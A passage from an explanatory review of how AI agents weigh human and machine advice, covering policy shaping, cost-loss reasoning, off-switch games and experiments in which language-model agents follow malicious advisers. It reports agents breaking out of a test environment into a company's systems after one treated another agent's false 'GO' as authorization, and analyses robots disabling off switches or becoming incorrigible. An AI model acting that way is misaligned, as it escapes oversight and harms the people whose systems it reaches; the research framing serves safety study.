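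One method was tested on a simulated vehicle that must cross a frozen lake, divided into square cells, without falling into holes. Before training, an adviser rates some of the cells from −2 (bad) to +2 (good). If she rates a cell −2 with an uncertainty of 0.5, the method represents her opinion as 0 belief, 0.5 disbelief and 0.5 uncertainty. An untrained vehicle next to that cell has a 25% chance of moving in each of four directions. After the method combines her opinion with the vehicle's initial probabilities, the chance of moving into the cell falls to 16%, and the chance of each other move rises to 28%.

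If the warning had an uncertainty of 0.8, the chance would fall only to about 22%. With no uncertainty it would fall to zero, so a fully confident warning acts as a veto. Dagenais and David want to separate ignorance from balanced evidence, but they inconsistently convert the untrained vehicle's 25% into an opinion with no uncertainty, although the vehicle knows nothing yet.

In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025), the advisers don't state their own uncertainty. Dagenais and David expected people to find this difficult, so they either set the uncertainty themselves or calculate it from the distance between the adviser and the cell. The table gives their results. The lake had 144 cells, about a fifth of them holes. The vehicle made 10,000 attempts to reach the goal and earned 1 point for each success. Without advice,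 it averaged 698 points.

| Uncertainty | Program rates all cells | Program rates holes and goal | Person rates 10% of cells | Person rates 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

Advice from a person who rated about 14 cells with no uncertainty worked almost as well as advice from a program that rated all 144. Advice on half as many cells became less useful much faster as uncertainty rose. At an uncertainty of 0.6 or more, the improvements over the unadvised vehicle were not statistically significant. Some averages were still several times higher, so the results probably varied greatly between runs.

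In the 2024 experiments, two people with partial knowledge also advised the vehicle together, and each was less certain about cells farther away from them. When each rated 10% of the cells, the vehicle averaged 7,552 points with advisers at the start and the goal, and 4,925 with advisers at the other two corners. The vehicle probably did better with the first pair because they were most certain about cells it had to pass through.

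Dagenais and David conclude that even uncertain advice helps, but they tested only one kind of uncertainty. The only adviser was one of the two researchers, who had a full map of the lake and never deliberately gave false advice. Raising the uncertainty only made the vehicle give less weight to ratings that were largely correct. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about an adviser who is sincerely unsure and sometimes wrong, and none about one who is confident and wrong. Under their formula, a confident false warning about the only safe route would stop the vehicle from ever trying it.

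### Learning from an expert that fails

An adviser can be wrong about the whole route and still be useful. In October 2026, Affinita, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, using a larger frozen lake where a third of the cells were holes and the ice sent the vehicle sideways 30% of the time. The expert was a route-planning program rather than a person. Its plan did not account for slipping. It followed the shortest route, which passed right beside the holes, and never reached the goal.

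The only reward was at the goal, and an ordinary learning program with no expert never left the start. Three other methods of learning from the expert reached the goal in 0%, 4% and 28% of attempts, while the new method reached it in 98.5%. Its learner followed the expert's general route but moved away from the holes.

Affinita and colleagues divide each attempt into blocks of 100 steps and choose at random whether the expert or the learner controls each block. The expert's share of the blocks starts high, then rises when its blocks earn more reward than the learner's and falls when they earn less. During the expert's blocks, the learner also trains to imitate the expert. The method applies a small penalty for using the expert, because otherwise its share would stop falling once the two were equally good. Without this penalty, the expert never fully withdrew from 13 of 25 tasks in one benchmark.

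The method also stopped using a less accurate expert sooner. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, an expert with an accurate model kept some control for 9.8 million steps, while an expert whose model made the cart and pole ten times too light lost all control after 2.2 million.

The expert's share doesn't depend on the state, so the method can't rely on an adviser for databases and ignore the same adviser on networks. The learner makes up for this by finding out where the expert's route fails, which is possible only because it can try again after each fall. This expert isn't sane under Kosoy's definition, since it enters traps. An agent that followed it on a real lake would be lost before it learned anything. The result supports learning from flawed experts in simulation, but provides little evidence about following one when a mistake is permanent.

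### Advice as text

All these methods give advice a defined place in a calculation, whereas a language-model agent receives it as text. Software combines the developer's instructions, the user's request, the agent's notes, the results from its tools and any new messages into one sequence, called the context, and the model generates its next step from all of it. No separate term represents the adviser's accuracy. A developer could write "this engineer is right 80% of the time" into the context, but nothing ensures that the model will weigh her warning as policy shaping would. The weight her warning gets depends on the model's training and on everything else in the context, possibly including her choice of words.

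However, text can convey much more than a label. Policy shaping would record the engineer's message as one disapproval whether or not she gave a reason. If she explains that a colleague moved orders into two old tables, a language model can apply that explanation to both tables without waiting for another warning.

A system can accept advice in ordinary language and still keep the adviser's influence in a separate term. *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021) describes a method that turns such advice into a separate set of action probabilities and merges these with the agent's own. The advice in that work came from software.

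Text in the context, like advice on a single action, leaves the trained model unchanged, but its effect can last longer. A mistaken warning may influence every later step until the conversation ends or the software removes the text. The software can also remove a correct warning too early, which is how Summer Yue explained why her agent acted on her emails without asking first. If the agent saves a warning in a notes file, the warning can return in later sessions. If the developer uses the conversation for training, the warning may change the model and every copy of it.

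### Instructions and information

Since the context mixes text from many sources, developers need rules about whose instructions the model should follow. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, rank instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Tool results, attached files and quoted text have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. A developer or user can give such a source authority, for example by telling the agent to follow the steps in a particular file.

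Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, makes a similar division. It uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should act on: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. Claude should treat instructions from other people, other AI agents, documents and search results as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but shouldn't simply carry them out.

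Under both documents, how the agent should treat the engineer's warning depends on how it arrives. If she types "stop" as the user, it is an instruction. If the agent uses a tool to read a team chat and finds the same warning there, it is information, and the agent has to decide what to do about it. Even then, a message saying that a table is live is evidence that it is, whoever sent it.

These rules settle who has authority, but the person with authority may be wrong. A user who knows nothing about the database outranks a database administrator who comments in the team chat, even though the administrator is more likely to know whether a table is live. If the administrator warns that it is live and the user says "carry on", a model could follow the ranking and still check the table, or tell the user about the warning, before it deletes anything.

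The constitution does distinguish between some kinds of advice. It asks Claude to scrutinise requests that unlock behaviour more than requests to be more careful, so warnings should get less scrutiny than all-clears. It also tells Claude to check consequential approvals against other information, especially when the action is irrevocable. If an AI agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved. Neither document assigns an adviser a number like *C*, though, and both describe what the developers intend, which may differ from what their models do when a warning arrives.

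## How much weight a warning deserves

Policy shaping describes an adviser with a single number, her chance of being right. This isn't enough for warnings. If only 1% of an agent's actions are dangerous, an engineer who never warns is right 99% of the time but misses every dangerous action. The weight a warning deserves depends on the adviser's hit rate, her false-alarm rate, how common the danger is and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

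### From a warning to a decision

Suppose an agent changes settings on a company's servers, and one change in 100 would cause an outage. An engineer sees every change before the agent applies it. She warns about 80% of the dangerous changes (her hit rate) and 10% of the harmless ones (her false-alarm rate). Of 10,000 changes, 100 are dangerous and she warns about 80 of them. The other 9,900 are harmless and she warns about 990 of those. So 80 of her 1,070 warnings are right, and a change she warns about has about a 7.5% chance of causing an outage, compared with 1% for all changes.

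Bayes' rule gives the same result. If *p* is the share of changes that are dangerous, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then:

chance of danger after a warning = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Whether a 7.5% chance of an outage justifies pausing depends on how much harm the outage and the pause would each do. If the outage would do 50 times as much harm as the pause, and pausing would prevent it, the agent should pause whenever the chance of an outage is above 2% (1/50). It should therefore pause when she warns, even though more than nine in ten of her warnings are false alarms. Without a warning, it should go ahead.

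Weather forecasters call this 2% the cost-loss ratio and use it to work out what a forecast is worth. The paper *Predictability and economic value* measures that worth as a share of what a perfect forecast would save. An agent that ignores the engineer loses 0.5 per change on average (1% of 50). If it follows her warnings, it loses 0.107 per change to pauses and 0.1 to the outages she misses, or 0.207 in total. With a perfect adviser, it would lose only 0.01. The engineer therefore provides about 60% of the possible saving.

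According to CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, a forecast is most valuable when the frequency of danger equals the cost-loss ratio. Its value is then the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 70% for this engineer. Without her warnings, the agent would be undecided at that frequency. Her messages can change what it should do only if between about 0.25% and 8.4% of changes are dangerous. Below that range, the agent should go ahead despite her warnings, and above it, the agent should pause even when she says nothing.

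An adviser who raises too many false alarms can lose all her influence. If the engineer becomes more nervous and warns about 40% of harmless changes without catching any more dangerous ones, her warning raises the agent's estimate of the chance of an outage to only 1.98%, and the agent should go ahead. Roulston and Smith (2004) found that when people may stop complying with weather warnings after too many false alarms, forecasters can do more good by warning only when the probability is some way above the cost-loss ratio. The engineer could instead say how sure she is, which works if the agent keeps separate records for her confident and tentative warnings.

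### If the adviser may be compromised

Now suppose that, with probability *q*, an intruder controls the engineer's account and always sends a warning, perhaps to delay a repair. The effective hit rate becomes *q* + (1 − *q*)*H*, and the effective false-alarm rate becomes *q* + (1 − *q*)*F*.

| Chance the adviser is compromised | Warnings when there is danger | Warnings when there is none | Chance of danger after a warning | What the agent should do |
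|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 7.5% | Pause |
| 0.2 | 84% | 28% | 2.9% | Pause |
| 0.37 | 87% | 43% | 2.0% | Either |
| 0.5 | 90% | 55% | 1.6% | Go on |

The possibility of an intruder greatly increases the false-alarm rate but hardly changes the hit rate, because the real engineer would have warned about most dangerous changes anyway. A fairly suspicious agent should still pause. A warning from this kind of intruder carries no information, so it cannot push the chance of danger below the original 1%.

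An intruder who always warns is also easy to detect. The real engineer warns about only 10.7% of changes, so a single warning raises the chance that the account is compromised from 20% to 70%. If the agent then gets a warning about the next change, the chance that this change is dangerous is only about 1.3%, and the agent should go ahead. This calculation treats the two changes as unrelated, but if both touch the same faulty server, the real engineer may have good reason to warn twice. A cleverer intruder would also choose when to warn.

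### What silence is worth

If the engineer has seen a change and says nothing, that is also evidence, and the chance of an outage falls from 1% to 0.22%. This doesn't change what the agent should do, because it would have gone ahead at 1%.

Silence matters for riskier work. If 5% of changes are dangerous, the agent should normally pause. But when a reliable engineer sees the change and doesn't object, the chance of an outage falls to 1.2% and the agent can go ahead. Her silence is then as good as an all-clear, and an intruder who blocks her messages can supply it. If *q* is now the chance that the agent would hear nothing whatever the danger, then:

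chance of danger after silence = *p*(*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *H*)) / [*p*(*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *H*)) + (1 − *p*)(*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *F*))]

When *q* is 0.1, the chance of danger is 1.6% and the agent can still go ahead. When *q* is 0.5, the chance is 3.2% and the agent should pause. The decision changes just below 0.2, so in these examples silence stops affecting the decision at about half the level of suspicion at which a warning does.

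An engineer's silence usually has an innocent explanation. She may be at lunch, or she may have missed the message among fifty others. These possibilities all count towards *q*, and together they could easily exceed 20%. An agent therefore needs some evidence that she looked at the change before it takes her silence as permission.

### Learning how reliable an adviser is

The agent can estimate these rates from the adviser's record. A simple method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real counts, so that a short record can't produce an estimate of 0% or 100%. If the engineer warned about 8 of 10 dangerous changes, her estimated hit rate is 75% (9/12). The agent can learn the false-alarm rate faster than the hit rate, because harmless changes are common and only about ten in 1,000 changes are dangerous.

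A worse problem is that a successful warning removes the evidence that it was right. If the agent abandons every change the engineer warns about, nobody finds out which of those changes would have caused an outage. The agent sees outcomes only for the changes she didn't warn about. The table shows two explanations that fit the agent's records equally well, with average figures for 1,000 changes.

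| | The engineer is skilled | The engineer is guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous changes | 10 | 2.24 |
| Warnings | 107 | 107 |
| Outages after she was silent | 2 | 2 |
| Dangerous changes among those she warned about | 8 | 0.24 |

The agent sees 107 warnings and two outages either way. It should heed her if the first explanation is true and ignore her if the second is, but it cannot learn which is true from any amount of further data of this kind. An agent that trusts a useless adviser from the start may therefore go on trusting her forever.

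There are several ways to get the missing evidence. One is to investigate the abandoned changes, for example by running them on a test server. Another is to compare outage rates. If about 1% of changes caused outages in an earlier period with no adviser, a drop to 0.2% suggests that she is catching most of the dangerous ones. Designers can also plant dangerous changes and see whether she notices, as Anthropic did with its testers. Ignoring some warnings at random would work as well, but if she is skilled, the average loss from ignoring a warning is 2.7 higher than from pausing. This method should not be used when the harm is a trap.

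With three or more advisers, the agent can learn something from how often they agree, even if it never sees an outcome. Suppose three engineers judge the same changes, each is right more often than wrong, and their errors are independent. Each is also equally accurate on dangerous and harmless changes. Define an adviser's edge as twice her accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. For any two of them:

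2 × agreement rate − 1 = first adviser's edge × second adviser's edge

Suppose the first and second engineers agree on 74% of changes, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. The products of each pair's edges are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. The square of the first engineer's edge is 0.48 × 0.16/0.12, or 0.64. Her edge is therefore 0.8, which means she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second engineer and 60% for the third.

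This method fails badly when advisers share their mistakes. Suppose the second and third engineers are both right 60% of the time, but they read the same notes and always give the same answer. The first engineer, who is still right 90% of the time, agrees with each of them on 58% of changes. The calculation now puts the other two at 100% accuracy and her at 58%. The method also works poorly when dangerous changes are rare. If 99% of changes are harmless, agreement mostly reflects how advisers judge harmless changes, and is little evidence of whether they would spot a dangerous one.

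### Confidently wrong

A system can also learn from an expert's results, but those results may mislead it if it assumes the expert is competent. In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025) study a learner trying to find the best of several actions while an expert works on the same problem. The learner sees the expert's results but not the actions that produced them. It starts with a list of possible worlds, each specifying the results each action tends to produce. For each world, it calculates how likely the expert's latest result would be if the expert had taken the best action there. It then shifts its belief towards the worlds that make the result more likely.

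The expert's results are useful only if they help the learner tell which world it is in. In simulations where the best action in the true world always gave the same distinctive result, a learner that could choose between the expert's results and its own had 99% less regret after 500 steps than one that used only its own. Where the worlds differed slightly, choosing between the two sources was about 10% better than using either alone. Where the best action produced the same pattern of results in every world, the expert's results were useless, because the learner couldn't tell from a success alone which action had led to it.

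All this assumes that the expert always takes the best action. To see what happens otherwise, suppose a nightly job runs in one of two possible worlds. In world A, archiving is best and the job finishes on time on 80% of nights. In world B, deleting is best and the job finishes on time on 40%. A is the true world, but the learner initially considers them equally likely. If 30% of the results it sees follow B's pattern, the job appears to finish on time on 68 nights out of 100, and the odds are then about 160,000 to 1 in favour of A. If 60% do, the job appears to finish on time on 56 nights, and the odds are about 14,000 to 1 in favour of B.

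With these invented figures, the threshold is about 47%. Misleading results below it only slow the learner down, but above it, more data makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer, so its regret keeps growing for as long as it runs. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call such a learner "confidently wrong" and show that the threshold depends on the problem. In their simulations, an expert who made random mistakes was at worst no help, but one who deliberately steered the learner towards the worst available belief could leave it worse off than if it had never seen the expert's results.

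The proposed remedy drops the assumption that the expert is optimal. The learner considers combinations of a possible world and a possible policy for the expert, such as "world A, and the expert takes the best action half the time". It updates the probability of every combination after each new result. It then estimates whether it would learn more about which action is best from the expert's next result or its own, and uses that one.

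The test used 500 possible worlds, 20 actions and an expert who took the best action half the time and a random one otherwise. Where the expert's results could distinguish between worlds, the trusting learner had high regret throughout, while the learner that modelled the expert detected that the expert was unreliable and switched to its own results. So in this test the remedy worked because the learner ignored a poor expert, not because it extracted what the expert still knew.

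Jarne Ornia and colleagues present the remedy as a conjecture, and they didn't test it against an expert who was trying to mislead. The remedy also assumes that the expert's policy never changes and that the expert can't fabricate results. The expert may choose bad actions, but the learner always sees their real results. When someone types "that table is live", the agent sees only a sentence, which could be false. The learner also discovers that the expert is unreliable partly by trying actions itself, which it can't safely do near a trap.

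### When deferring to a person pays

In these examples, the adviser knows something about the world. She may also know better than the machine what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the person its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

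Consider an action that is worth +4 to her with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average (0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5). If the robot waits and she always chooses correctly, it gets the +4 when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, for an average of 2.4. If she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth:

2.4 × (1 − *e*) − 2 × *e* = 2.4 − 4.4*e*

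This is more than 0.4 as long as *e* is below about 45%. A person only slightly better than a coin toss is worth consulting here, because the robot itself has so little idea whether the action is good. The more confident the robot is, the better she has to be:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect person | Waiting pays if she errs less than |
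|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 2.40 | 45% |
| 80% | 2.20 | 3.20 | 24% |
| 95% | 3.55 | 3.80 | 6% |
| 99% | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, however confident the robot is. They also consider a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is:

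σ² × (how strongly her decision depends on the action's value) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

If her decision had nothing to do with the action's value, the first term would be zero, and the robot would do at least as well by choosing for itself. Deferring to her helps only when the robot is unsure and her decisions depend enough on what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler can't tell whether it is driving badly, so putting an off switch within the child's reach would be a mistake.

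In the simulations, making the robot very unsure of itself strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The robot did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise notes that a robot that is too uncertain defers so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful.

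### When the person can only advise

In the off-switch game, the person can veto the robot's action once the robot decides to wait. If she could only advise the robot to stop or go, it would treat her advice as evidence.

In the +4 and −5 example, this makes no difference as long as she errs less than 45% of the time, because the robot's best response is to do what she says. If she errs half the time and has a veto, waiting for her is worth 0.2, less than the 0.4 from acting at once, so the robot has a reason to avoid asking her. If she can only advise, the robot can hear her answer, ignore it and still get 0.4. The robot never has a reason to avoid advice when asking for it doesn't lower the payoff. If she were wrong more than about 55% of the time, the robot would do best to do the opposite of what she said.

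The disadvantage appears when the robot is overconfident. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being good, the robot puts that chance at 99%, and the person errs 10% of the time. When she says "stop", the robot lowers its estimate only to 92%, so it always acts anyway. It earns 0.4 per action, where obeying her would have earned 1.96. A veto that the robot can't get around would prevent this. But by the table above, a robot that is 99% confident would rather disable its off switch than wait for someone who errs 10% of the time.

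Advice can also do better than a veto, because a person can convey more in a sentence than by pressing a switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant has to delete some files by running code. The code works on only one of two versions of an operating system, 1.0 or 2.0. Only the human knows which version her computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

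| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer has 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, her best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. She and the assistant do better, at 1.75, if it runs the old code without asking and waits only when it has the new code. If she can tell the assistant her version, it can run the code only when it matches that version, which is worth 2.

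Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the human can communicate everything she observes, there is an optimal arrangement in which the assistant never defers to her, and if the assistant can communicate everything it observes, there is one in which it always defers. The result supports giving the human an advisory role when she can easily state what she knows, and a veto when the assistant can report its observations more easily than she can report hers. It assumes that she is rational, that she and the assistant have the same goal, and that sending messages carries no penalty.

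An adviser who shares the machine's goal has no reason to lie. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person who sends a robot examples of her preferences, which the robot uses to estimate what she wants before it decides whether to wait. The paper shows that she gains nothing by sending false examples. It also confirms, with real machine-learning models, that a robot has a reason to leave its off switch available to an error-prone person only if it is still unsure what she wants. A compromised adviser doesn't share the robot's goal, so the result about lying doesn't apply.

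These games involve a single decision. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) considers a series of decisions in which the human knows what she wants and the AI knows how good its proposals are. An override can correct one action and inform later decisions. In this model, the AI's actions don't change the situation it faces next, so it can't fall into a trap.

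### When the machine's model is wrong

The argument for deference depends on the robot having a sensible model of what people value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which a programmer's error in that model removes the robot's reason to follow a shutdown command. Carey argues for systems that would obey as long as one small, verified component worked correctly, even if the rest of the model were wrong.

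Milli and colleagues, whose proof about obedience appeared in the first section, looked for a way that a robot could notice such an error itself. They compared two robots that infer a person's preferences from her orders. The first, which is the best in theory, combines her orders with prior beliefs about what she wants. The second has no prior beliefs and picks the preferences that make her orders most likely. In simulations, the second robot followed nearly every order at first and grew less obedient as it learned, until it obeyed only the orders that were right. When the person made more errors, it eventually gained more by disobeying but took longer to learn when to disobey.

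The simpler robot has a practical advantage. Milli and colleagues prove that it takes the same actions even if its designers misjudge how error-prone the person is, provided her errors follow the pattern the model assumes. The same misjudgment may change what the theoretically best robot does. The simpler robot is also at least as likely as any other robot of this type to obey a person's first order, refusing only if no preferences in its model could make that order the best choice.

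For example, suppose an agent's model includes only two things an engineer might care about, storage and speed. Deleting a table is best for both, keeping it is worst for both, and archiving is in between. She should say "delete" if she cares about storage and speed, or "keep" if she wants less of both. No combination of these preferences makes "archive" the clear favourite. When she says "archive", the agent can conclude that she made a mistake, or that she cares about something missing from its model, such as being able to get the data back.

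Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its first. If the answer is nearly always yes, it starts using its own judgement. Otherwise it assumes that its model is missing something and goes on obeying. In simulations, robots with this test did better than robots without it when the model left something out, and just as well when the model was complete. Adding irrelevant features to the model made robots more obedient than they needed to be but did no lasting harm, so designers who are unsure what people care about should include too many features rather than too few.

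The test can't distinguish a gap in the robot's model from a person who gives senseless orders, and the robot obeys in both cases. That works well when the person is a competent engineer whose reasons the robot doesn't understand. But an intruder could make the robot fail the test by giving ten inexplicable orders at the start, and the robot would then obey every later order.

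## How language-model agents respond to advice

A language-model agent has no explicit term for an adviser's reliability, so researchers have to find out by experiment how much weight it gives to advice. They can compare how agents do on the same task with and without advice. In most of these experiments the adviser is a program or an invented partner, so the results are only indirect evidence of how agents respond to human advisers.

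### Helpful and malicious advisers

Robinson and colleagues tested six recent models as agents on three kinds of task:

- In web navigation, the agent follows links between websites to find a safe download of a video game. The pages come from real sites, some of which carry scams or viruses.
- In online shopping, it chooses one of four listings for the same item. One is the best deal and one is a scam.
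- In code merging, it picks one of four proposed changes to a program. One fixes a security hole, while the others only appear to fix it or create new holes.

Before each choice, the agent received what its instructions called a suggestion from an outside adviser. The adviser was another language model, GPT-5, which had the right answer. GPT-5's instructions were to guide the agent towards that answer in some runs and away from it in others.

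In one of the shopping tasks, a seller offered a 1969 convertible for $40,000, about half the price of two of the other cars. The helpful adviser warned that a price so far below the market called for extra caution, while the malicious one presented it as a reason to buy.

The table shows how often the agents succeeded, averaged over the six models. The last two columns give results with Robinson and colleagues' filter, described below.

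| Task | No adviser | Bad advice | Good advice | Bad advice, with filter | Good advice, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79% | 29% | 83% | 71% | 67% |
| Online shopping | 68% | 22% | 92% | 67% | 72% |
| Code merging | 67% | 41% | 98% | 63% | 83% |
| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% | 67% | 74% |

Without the filter, bad advice lowered the success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average, and good advice raised it by 19.9.

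The helpful adviser knew the answer, so an agent that failed despite its help had probably ignored good advice. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B never failed this way. Claude Opus 4.8 did 25% of the time, and its success rate in shopping was lower with good advice (60%) than with none (70%). Bad advice cut its success rate in web navigation from 75% to zero, so it wasn't simply more sceptical than the others. But in code merging it resisted bad advice better than any other model, with its success rate falling from 70% to 60%, and it reached 90% with good advice. An agent that handles advice well in one kind of work may therefore handle it badly in another.

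Being good at a task gave agents little protection against bad advice. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, Robinson and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation (0.28) between success without an adviser and success under bad advice. With so few combinations, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

The experiment used only four web navigation tasks, ten shopping tasks and ten coding tasks, so each web task accounts for 25 percentage points of the web score. The overall drop is too large and too consistent to be chance, but the figures for individual models are rough. The adviser also knew the right answer and wrote a new argument against it for each choice, whereas most people who give bad advice are just mistaken, like an engineer who has confused two tables. Grok 4.5 refused to look for pirated software until the instructions called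 web navigation a game, and that wording may have made the agents less careful.

Agents have followed bad advice outside experiments too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Robinson and colleagues describe one agent that wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board the agents had improvised, and set an artificial six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this false all-clear as authorization and ran the code, although the other agent had no authority to approve it.

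### Recognising bad advice and following it

To find out why the agents followed bad advice, Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate each suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The average rating was −0.47 for the malicious adviser's suggestions and +0.54 for the helpful one's. The agents could often recognise a harmful suggestion when asked to rate it, but they followed many when asked only to choose an action. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to naive trust in the adviser.

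Another possibility is that the agents didn't evaluate the advice until somebody asked them to. Similarly, a person who buys a fake concert ticket might well have spotted the fraud if a friend had asked whether it was a scam. If this explanation is right, designers should make the agent evaluate every suggestion, whereas if the problem is trust, they should change what the agent believes about advisers.

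Robinson and colleagues added a reminder to agents' instructions that a suggestion could be helpful or manipulative, and that they should follow it only if they believed it was correct. Success under bad advice rose from 31% to 49%, but success under good advice fell from 91% to 76%. The gain under bad advice was 25 points or more in web navigation and shopping, but less than one point in code merging. The reminder may have worked partly by correcting the original instructions, since calling someone an adviser implies that their advice is worth having.

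### A filter between the adviser and the agent

The filter goes further by keeping the adviser's words away from the part of the system that decides. It makes three separate queries to the model:

1. The first reads the advice and extracts only the action it recommends.
2. The second rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the advice. This rating is *v*.
3. The third chooses an action as if there were no adviser.

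Ordinary software then updates a trust score between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5. It treats (1 + *v*)/2 as the chance that a helpful adviser would make such a suggestion and (1 − *v*)/2 as the chance that a malicious one would. Bayes' rule turns these into a new probability that the adviser is helpful, *P*, and the trust score moves part of the way towards it:

new trust = old trust + 0.5 × |*v*| × (*P* − old trust)

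If the advised action differs from the agent's own choice, the software compares trust with the agent's competence, meaning its estimated success rate without an adviser. The software follows the advice if trust is higher and keeps the agent's own choice otherwise.

Suppose the agent's competence is 0.7 and the adviser makes three suggestions, each of which the model rates at 0.6.

| Suggestion | Trust before | *P* | Trust after | What the agent does |
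|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.59 | Takes its own action |
| Second | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.67 | Takes its own action |
| Third | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.73 | Follows the advice |

The agent rejects two good suggestions before it follows one. A malicious adviser whose suggestions get negative ratings never gains enough trust to be followed. This is why the filter raised success by 36.4 points under bad advice and lowered it by 17.2 points under good advice.

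The loss was large partly because the shopping and coding tasks seem to have involved only one choice each, so the agent never received a third suggestion. After a single suggestion with a positive rating *v*, trust is 0.5 + *v*²/4. An agent with a competence of 0.7 therefore follows the advice only if it rates the suggested action above 0.89. Trust can't exceed 0.75 at this point, so an agent with a competence of 0.8 never follows the advice.

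Robinson and colleagues also ran the filter with fixed values for competence, and the results fit this arithmetic. With competence set to 0.8, agents in these two tasks succeeded 67% to 70% of the time whether the advice was good or bad, about the same as with no adviser. With competence set to 0.2, they always followed the adviser, because a single suggestion can never push trust below that value. They succeeded every time with good advice and never with bad.

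Under its normal settings, the filter mostly makes agents ignore their adviser. If half the advisers are malicious, the averages in the table give a success rate of about 70% with the filter, slightly below the 71% agents achieved with no adviser. On these figures, agents do best with unfiltered advice when fewer than about 32% of advisers are malicious, and with no adviser when more than about 39% are. The filter is the best option only between those two levels, and by less than half a percentage point. It might do better if an agent worked with the same person for months, because trust would have time to build up.

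A different setting could make better use of the model's ratings. With competence set to 0.5, an agent facing a single choice follows any suggestion it rates above zero. Agents then succeeded in shopping 58% of the time with bad advice and 93% with good advice, and in coding 55% of the time with bad advice and 100% with good advice. If good and bad advisers are equally common, the average success rate is about 77%, ten percentage points higher than with no adviser.

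The same setting did badly in web navigation, with success rates of 46% under bad advice and 33% under good advice. The pages looked so dangerous that the models gave even the right links low ratings, averaging 0.05, so a helpful adviser lost trust for giving correct advice. The ratings were also wrong in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The models rated bad moves too highly there, and the filter, which depends on those ratings, did worse than the simple reminder.

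For warnings, a more serious problem is that the query that rates an action doesn't include the advice. Suppose the engineer writes, "Stop, a colleague moved the orders into that table this morning." The filter extracts "stop" and discards the reason. The rating query contains only the agent's notes, which list the table as unused, so stopping gets a low rating. The agent then trusts the engineer less because she knows something its notes leave out. The filter guards against persuasion by discarding the adviser's facts along with her arguments, so it would reject the broken-leg warnings that make a human adviser valuable. Robinson and colleagues' tests couldn't reveal this, because their adviser knew the answer but had no facts about the options beyond those the agent had.

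The filter also does not factor in how much harm a mistake would do. If trust is 0.6 and competence is 0.7, the agent goes ahead whether a mistake would waste a minute or destroy every order.

### Needless checks and missed lessons

Robinson and colleagues' agents had to judge an unknown adviser from a message, whereas the models in Chu and Huang (2026), *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, received much more information. Each of 324 scenarios specified how likely a partner was to succeed, what every action cost and what feedback it would produce. The model then made three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on the partner, pay for a check or take over the work. Because the rules were fully specified, Chu and Huang could calculate the best decision at every stage. The partners were simulated and did not try to persuade the models.

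In 15 of the scenarios, the best first move cost slightly more initially but gave information about the partner that saved more later. The table shows how often each model made the best choice in all three decisions, and how often it made the best first move in those 15 scenarios.

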